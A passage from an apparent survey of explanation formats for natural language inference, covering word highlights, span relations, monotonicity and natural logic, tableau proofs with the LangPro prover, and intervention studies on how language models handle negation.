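Later results are no more consistent. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* describes previous findings as mixed and cites work in which highlights did not necessarily help on a new kind of text. Highlights also improved SLR-NLI's sentence accuracy only very slightly.

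Written reasons don't reliably help either. Camburu and colleagues' model got 83.96 per cent of SNLI labels right when it also learned to write reasons, and 84.01 per cent when it didn't. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, trained language models on step-by-step reasons for Chinese language tasks. Their smallest model averaged 73.4 per cent when trained on labels alone and 68.1 per cent when a reason followed each label. Calculating the training errors for labels and reasons separately raised the average to 77.0 per cent, apparently because a long reason otherwise outweighs the label in training. As with G-TEx, whether the explanations helped could depend on how they entered the model, so a failure to improve accuracy is poor evidence that an annotation lacks information.

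### What readers infer from marked words

Experiments with programs don't show how people interpret highlights. In two studies, readers rated how important they thought the marked words were, using displays that marked each word to show its importance score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), word length, sentence length and practice with the task all affected the ratings, so readers were not responding only to the displayed scores. Adjusting the display could compensate for the effects of word length and repeated exposure.

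*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) found that marking a word's neighbours also changes how important the word seems. The effect depended on which side the neighbour was on and on whether the words belonged together. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues question whether explanations should keep marking individual words. In the truck pair, for example, readers might judge "leans" differently if "over" is marked too. Marking "leans over" as a single span would avoid some of this problem.

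These studies suggest that highlights are an imperfect way to communicate even the importance of words, which is all they are supposed to record. However, the studies measured judgements of importance, not whether readers could work out how the marked words were related. An experiment on that question could show people sentence pairs with highlights, unlabelled span pairs or named relations, and ask them to write down the reason for the label. In the earlier test with news headlines, people's similarity ratings improved when they read sentences about phrase relations, but the test compared this with giving no explanation, not with showing highlights.

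*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) proposes showing readers of AI-generated text how a source supports a statement, instead of only whether it does. It requires the named support relations to be clear enough for annotators to apply consistently and for readers to understand and use. It leaves testing these relations with people for future work.

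## Negation, quantifiers and proof steps that span relations do not record

A complete and correct list of span relations can still fail to determine the label. "No animal barked" entails "No dog barked", because dogs are animals. The sentences differ only in "animal" and "dog", and the premise has the more general word. SpanEx annotators would call this a hypernym in the premise, which their rules did not allow for entailment pairs. The rules suit sentences such as "A dog barked", which entails "An animal barked", but "no" reverses the direction of the inference.

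Other pairs have no lexical relation to record. In an example from Abzianidze, "Not all birds fly" entails "Some bird does not fly". The two sentences share their nouns and verbs, and the inference depends entirely on "not", "all" and "some".

In a pair from HANS, the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor". Every content word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. It does entail "The actor paid the doctor", which has the same matching words. A list of matching words cannot distinguish the two hypotheses because it does not record who paid whom.

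A relation can also be true in one sentence and false in another. "Slow down", like "halt", entails "treat" when a drug slows down a disease, but not when hot weather slows down a runner. Longer spans solve this problem, since "slow down Alzheimer's disease" entails "treat Alzheimer's disease" wherever the words occur. But the longer relation applies to far fewer sentences.

The problem affects programs that store and reuse such relations. Abzianidze analysed the errors of LangPro, a program that proves inferences between English sentences, and found that its rare false proofs came mainly from wrong word senses and mistakes in the dataset's labels. *Learning as Abduction*, a 2020 paper on the same program, ran it in reverse to infer which word relations best explain the labels of known pairs. The paper reports that the relations learned this way improved results on SICK, a dataset of simple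 sentence pairs, by 1.4 per cent and that precision stayed above 94 per cent. Reuse seems fairly safe on SICK, but its sentences describe a narrow range of everyday scenes.

### How a context changes a relation

Logicians describe the effect of "no" in terms of monotonicity. Let $f$ be a sentence with a gap in it, and let $y$ be more general than $x$. The gap is upward monotone if $f(x)$ entails $f(y)$, and downward monotone if $f(y)$ entails $f(x)$. The gap in "A ___ barked" is upward monotone, and the gap in "No ___ barked" is downward monotone. The gap in "Most ___ talk" is neither, because "Most humans talk" and "Most animals talk" do not entail each other.

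A quantifier can treat its noun and its verb differently.

| Quantifier | Noun | Verb | Example of an entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Some" | Upward | Upward | "Some dog barked loudly", so "Some animal barked" |
| "No" | Downward | Downward | "No animal barked", so "No dog barked loudly" |
| "Every" | Downward | Upward | "Every dog barked loudly", so "Every poodle barked" |
| "Not every" | Upward | Downward | "Not every dog barked", so "Not every animal barked loudly" |

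Two reversals cancel out. "Nobody can enter without pants" entails "Nobody can enter without clothes", because "without" reverses the relation between "pants" and "clothes" and "nobody" reverses it again. A program therefore has to work out which words are inside the scope of which others, rather than flip a relation whenever it finds a negative word.

Monotonicity deals only with more general and more specific expressions, so it cannot explain why "Stimpy is a cat" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle". MacCartney and Manning (2009) added relations of exclusion in *An extended model of natural logic*. They treat the meanings of two expressions as sets $x$ and $y$ within a universe $U$ of everything under discussion. The sets divide $U$ into four regions (in both, only in $x$, only in $y$, in neither). Each region may be empty or not, which gives 16 cases. In nine of them, $x$ or $y$ is empty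 or covers all of $U$. The other seven are the basic relations.

| Relation | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | $x=y$ | "couch" and "sofa" |
| Forward entailment | $x\subset y$ | "crow" and "bird" |
| Reverse entailment | $x\supset y$ | "European" and "French" |
| Negation | No overlap, and together they cover $U$ | "human" and "nonhuman" |
| Alternation | No overlap, and something is in neither | "cat" and "dog" |
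| Cover | Some overlap, and together they cover $U$ | "animal" and "nonhuman" |
| Independence | Anything else | "hungry" and "hippo" |

The same relations hold between whole sentences if each sentence stands for the set of situations in which it is true. Equivalence and forward entailment then correspond to the label "entailment", negation and alternation correspond to "contradiction", and the other three relations correspond to "neutral".

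SpanEx uses the single term "antonym" for both negation and alternation, but "not" affects the two relations differently. Negating both "human" and "nonhuman" preserves the negation relation, since something cannot be both not human and not nonhuman. Negating both "French" and "German" changes alternation to cover. "The wine is not French" and "The wine is not German" are compatible, since a wine can be neither French nor German, so the label is neutral despite the antonyms.

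Quantifiers also affect whether two sentences contradict each other. "Everyone was early" contradicts "Everyone was late", but "Someone was early" and "Someone was late" can both be true. By the same logic, "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking" should be neutral, but the SpanEx guidelines count them as a contradiction because annotators assume that both sentences describe the same two people. The span relations do not record this assumption.

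### Combining the relations

MacCartney and Manning determine the label in four steps:

1. Find a series of small edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis.
2. Identify the relation that each edit creates between the words involved.
3. Work out what this relation becomes at the level of the sentence, given the context of the edit. They call this projection.
4. Combine the results for all the edits.

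Replacing "animal" with "dog" turns "No animal barked" into "No dog barked." The lexical relation is reverse entailment, because "animal" is more general than "dog." "No" is downward monotone, so projection changes reverse entailment to forward entailment, and the label is entailment.

Now suppose that the hypothesis is "Some dog barked". A second edit replaces "no" with "some", which creates negation, because exactly one of "No dog barked" and "Some dog barked" is true. The fourth step combines two relations $R$ and $S$ with an operation called a join:

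$$R\bowtie S=\{(x,z):\text{there is a } y \text{ with } (x,y)\in R \text{ and } (y,z)\in S\}$$

The join of forward entailment and negation is alternation. "No animal barked" and "Some dog barked" cannot both be true, so the label is contradiction, but both are false if the only animal that barked was a fox.

Some joins are much less informative. If $x$ excludes $y$ and $y$ excludes $z$, then $x$ and $z$ could be identical, overlap or exclude each other. Of the 49 possible joins, 17 leave several relations open. NatLog, the program based on this method, treats all 17 as independence. MacCartney and Manning found that when they joined randomly chosen relations, all information was lost after an average of five joins.

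This is what goes wrong with the birds:

| Edit | New sentence | Relation to the previous sentence | Relation to the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "not" | "All birds fly" | Negation | Negation |
| Replace "all" with "some" | "Some birds fly" | Forward entailment | Cover |
| Negate "fly" | "Some birds do not fly" | Cover | Undetermined |

Because of how NatLog treats undetermined relations, it would label this pair neutral, although the premise entails the hypothesis. The pair is an example of de Morgan's laws for quantifiers, which MacCartney and Manning list among the fairly simple inferences that their method misses. They also had no general proof that the method is sound, because its result could in principle depend on the order of the edits.

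The method does well on the problems it was designed for. On FraCaS, a set of textbook-style inference problems grouped by topic, NatLog answered all but one of the single-premise quantifier problems correctly. Across all topics, its accuracy was 70 per cent and its precision 89 per cent. Its accuracy was 59 per cent on the longer, more natural texts of the 2007 entailment competition, which had only two labels.

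### Absorbing quantifiers into longer spans

Wu and colleagues decided against using these seven relations in EPR, their phrase-based classifier. They argue that fewer than 5 per cent of SNLI pairs contain explicit quantifiers, and that seven relations would be harder to learn from sentence labels than three. EPR's phrases are also meant to include the quantifiers. If it pairs "no animal" with "no dog", it can correctly classify the first phrase as entailing the second without any rules for how "no" affects entailment. EPR's grammatical rules also keep "not" in the same phrase as its verb.

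This works only when the operator is next to the word it affects. "No animal barked" also entails "No animal barked loudly", but here the natural phrase pairs are "no animal" with "no animal" and "barked" with "barked loudly". The second pair looks neutral, since barking need not be loud, so the sentence label would be neutral too. A span that included both "no" and "barked" would have to cover the whole sentence, and the relation between two whole sentences is the same as the label.

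The reply is still good for SNLI. Stacey and colleagues compare their classifier, SLR-NLI, with two earlier systems that predicted the seven relations. The system that predicted them for words got 81.2 per cent of SNLI labels right, and the one that predicted them for spans got 87.8 per cent. SLR-NLI got 90.3 per cent with the simple three-part rule.

Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, used a program to find hypotheses with operators that are not upward monotone, such as negation. It found them in 5.5 per cent of SNLI hypotheses (551 of 9,986) and 33 per cent of MNLI hypotheses (3,329 of 10,000). These figures do not show how often the operator affects the label, and the program misses conditionals and comparatives. It agreed with a human check on 87.5 per cent of 200 hypotheses. About 10 of the 25 disagreements involved words such as "only" and "many", whose monotonicity semanticists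 dispute. Even so, a rule that ignores monotonicity is much riskier for MNLI than for SNLI's photo captions.

### A proof of the Alzheimer's pair

Abzianidze proposes explaining labels with semantic tableaux, a proof method from the 1950s. To prove an entailment, one tries to describe a situation in which the premise is true and the hypothesis is false. If every attempt ends in an inconsistency, no such situation exists and the entailment holds.

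In the Alzheimer's pair, the premise is that drugs that slow or halt the disease work best when people take them early, and the hypothesis is "Alzheimer's disease is treated using drugs".

| Step | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The premise is true | Assumption |
| 2 | The hypothesis is false | Assumption |
| 3 | Something, called *d*, is a drug that slows down or halts the disease | Step 1 |
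| 4 | *d* is a drug | Step 3, reading "that" as "and" |
| 5 | *d* slows down or halts the disease | Step 3, in the same way |
| 6 | First branch: *d* slows down the disease | Step 5 |
| 7 | Second branch: *d* halts the disease | Step 5 |
| 8 | First branch: the disease is not treated using *d* | Steps 2 and 4 |
| 9 | Second branch: the disease is not treated using *d* | Steps 2 and 4 |

The proof splits into two branches at "or" because either alternative would make step 5 true. In the first branch, steps 6 and 8 conflict because "slow down" entails "treat". In the second, steps 7 and 9 conflict because "halt" entails "treat". These conflicts close both branches and complete the proof.

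Only the proof shows why both span relations are needed. If the drugs slowed down *and* halted the disease, the proof would not split into branches, and one relation would be enough. If they slowed down *or sped up* the disease, the second branch would stay open. It would describe a drug that speeds up the disease and isn't a treatment, which would make the premise true and the hypothesis false.

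Step 6 of the proof is about what the drug does, and step 8 is about what people use it for. Closing the branch therefore relies on the unstated assumption that someone is using the drug. The word "administer" could fill the same gap in a highlight.

The proof that "Not all birds fly" entails "Some bird does not fly" needs only one branch, which assumes that the first sentence is true and the second is false. If the first is true, there is some bird, *c*, that does not fly. If the second is false, every bird flies, including *c*. These two results contradict each other, and the proof uses no lexical relation to reach them.

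In another of Abzianidze's proofs, "Many birds hover high" contradicts "Few birds fly". The proof assumes that both are true and again has two branches. In one, something hovers without flying, which is impossible if hovering is a kind of flying. In the other, "many" and "few" apply to the same birds doing the same thing, which is also impossible. A list of span relations would contain the entailment from "hover" to "fly" and the opposition between "many" and "few". The list would be the same if the quantifiers were swapped, giving "Few birds hover high" and "Many birds fly", but both of those sentences could be true.

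### Four levels of explanation

Many uses do not need all the detail in a complete proof, so Abzianidze defines four tasks that require a model to supply progressively more of the proof.

| Level | Alzheimer's pair | Birds that do not fly |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical relations | "Slow down" and "halt" each entail "treat" | None |
| Relations and rules | Also the rules used, such as the one for "or" | The rules for "not all" and "some" |
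| Unlabelled proof | The statements and how they branch, without the reasons for each step | The statements about *c* |
| Complete proof | The same tree with its rules and relations | The same tree with its rules |

The first level is close to a list of span relations and is empty for the example about birds. The second identifies the kind of reasoning involved but not the order of the steps. Abzianidze would omit rules that only rearrange grammar to keep the trees short.

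Programs could score answers at every level without judging paraphrases, because explanations refer to words by their position in the premise or hypothesis. This avoids the main weakness of BLEU. However, a valid proof might apply the rules in a different order from the stored one, so a fair scoring program would need to check whether a proof is valid as well as compare it with the stored proof.

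A complete proof also partly addresses Abzianidze's worry that a language model may have memorized that "halt" entails "treat", because a whole proof is harder to produce from memory. But a model could still choose a label by some shortcut and then write a valid proof of it, which would show that the label is right but not how the model reached it. LangPro avoids this problem because it gets its entailment and contradiction labels from the proofs it finds.

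For language models, researchers can test for a reasoning step by intervening on the model's internal state. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, did this for negation. In one of their examples, the premise is "John did not visit PlaceA" and the hypothesis is "John visited PlaceA". They propose that a model first checks whether the sentences describe the same event and then compares their polarity, meaning whether each sentence affirms or denies the event. With one premise, the result is

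$$r=m\,p\,c$$

where $m$ is 1 if the events match and 0 if they don't, and $p$ and $c$ are the polarities of the premise and hypothesis, each $+1$ or $-1$. The answer is "true" if $r=1$, "false" if $r=-1$ and "unknown" if $r=0$. For John's visit, $r=1\times(-1)\times1=-1$.

Doan and colleagues copied part of a model's internal state from one problem into its state for another. If that part represents the polarity of the hypothesis, the answer should change predictably. In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, it changed as predicted in at least 88.1 per cent of cases under each of their controls. For the polarity of the premise, the figure was 70.2 per cent. This is better evidence that a model uses negation than any explanation it could write. However, the sentences were very simple, and the account being tested covers neither monotonicity nor the scope of quantifiers. Four of the seven models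 they first tested were less than 60 per cent accurate when the events did not match.

### Neutral pairs and the reach of proofs

Abzianidze offers no proofs for neutral pairs and leaves them to future research. A neutral label means that the premise proves neither the hypothesis nor its negation, so there is no single proof to display. A natural substitute would be a pair of example situations. If the premise is "An animal runs" and the hypothesis is "A dog runs", a situation where only a horse runs shows that the premise does not entail the hypothesis, and one where a dog runs shows that the two do not contradict each other. People already write explanations of this kind when they point out that the animal might be a horse. *Formalizing Formal Semantics* (2026) proposes testing models on controlled problems for which such counterexamples, or proofs, are available.

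A search for a proof can fail because the program lacks a fact, so a failed search is not a counterexample. Abzianidze analysed LangPro's errors and found that missing knowledge was the main reason it failed to find proofs. Without the fact that "halt" entails "treat", the second branch of the Alzheimer's proof would stay open, and the pair would look neutral.

On SICK, LangPro has an accuracy of 84 per cent, which Abzianidze describes as human level, and a precision of 94 per cent. It rarely proves something false but misses many true inferences. Ordinary BERT scores 85.5 per cent in the comparison by Stacey and colleagues, so using proofs lowers accuracy only slightly on this dataset. SICK is an easy test for this approach, though. Its roughly 10,000 pairs come from captions and video descriptions, and many differ by only one or two small, rule-generated changes. Stacey and colleagues doubt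 that such provers would transfer easily to SNLI, which covers a wider range of topics and reasoning. Skandalis and colleagues (2025) have since used LangPro on a French version of SICK, with results comparable to those for English and Dutch, but this did not test it on harder texts.

Abzianidze estimates that LangPro could produce proofs for at least 20,000 existing NLI problems. That would be large for a collection of structured explanations, but it is about 2 per cent of the more than one million problems in existing datasets.

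Language models could extend this coverage by translating sentences into logic for a prover. *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (2025) reports that the models often translated imprecisely, which makes even a flawless proof useless if it starts from the wrong statement. Newer models are much better at formal work. *Formalizing Formal Semantics* credits GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models with help on definitions and proofs that a single developer would have struggled to complete. It still recommends measuring translation separately from proof search.

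Even with better translation, many labels would not follow by deduction. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that entailment in NLI datasets sometimes rests only on what a speaker would suggest. In the truck pair, a prover could reach the label only by assuming that anyone who leans over a truck touches it. The proof would at least show where this doubtful assumption enters. Abzianidze acknowledges that the framework can't handle inductive reasoning or inference to the best explanation, and does not yet cover counting, comparatives and some other deductive topics.

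### The promised proof bank

In 2023, Abzianidze reported starting a "proof bank" of NLI problems with formal proofs and explanations in several formats. It does not seem to have been released. In March 2026, the publication list on Utrecht University's page *Dr. Lasha Abzianidze PhD* ran to 2025 and included no such resource.

*Semantic Modeling of Textual Entailment* (Toledo, 2015) describes SemAnTE, a much older and smaller public corpus based on a similar idea. It contains 600 pairs, two thirds of them positive examples, and human annotators used a formal model of meaning to explain the entailments. Without a larger collection, researchers cannot yet repeat for proofs the comparisons they have made between highlights and span relations, such as testing whether each helps a model write better reasons.
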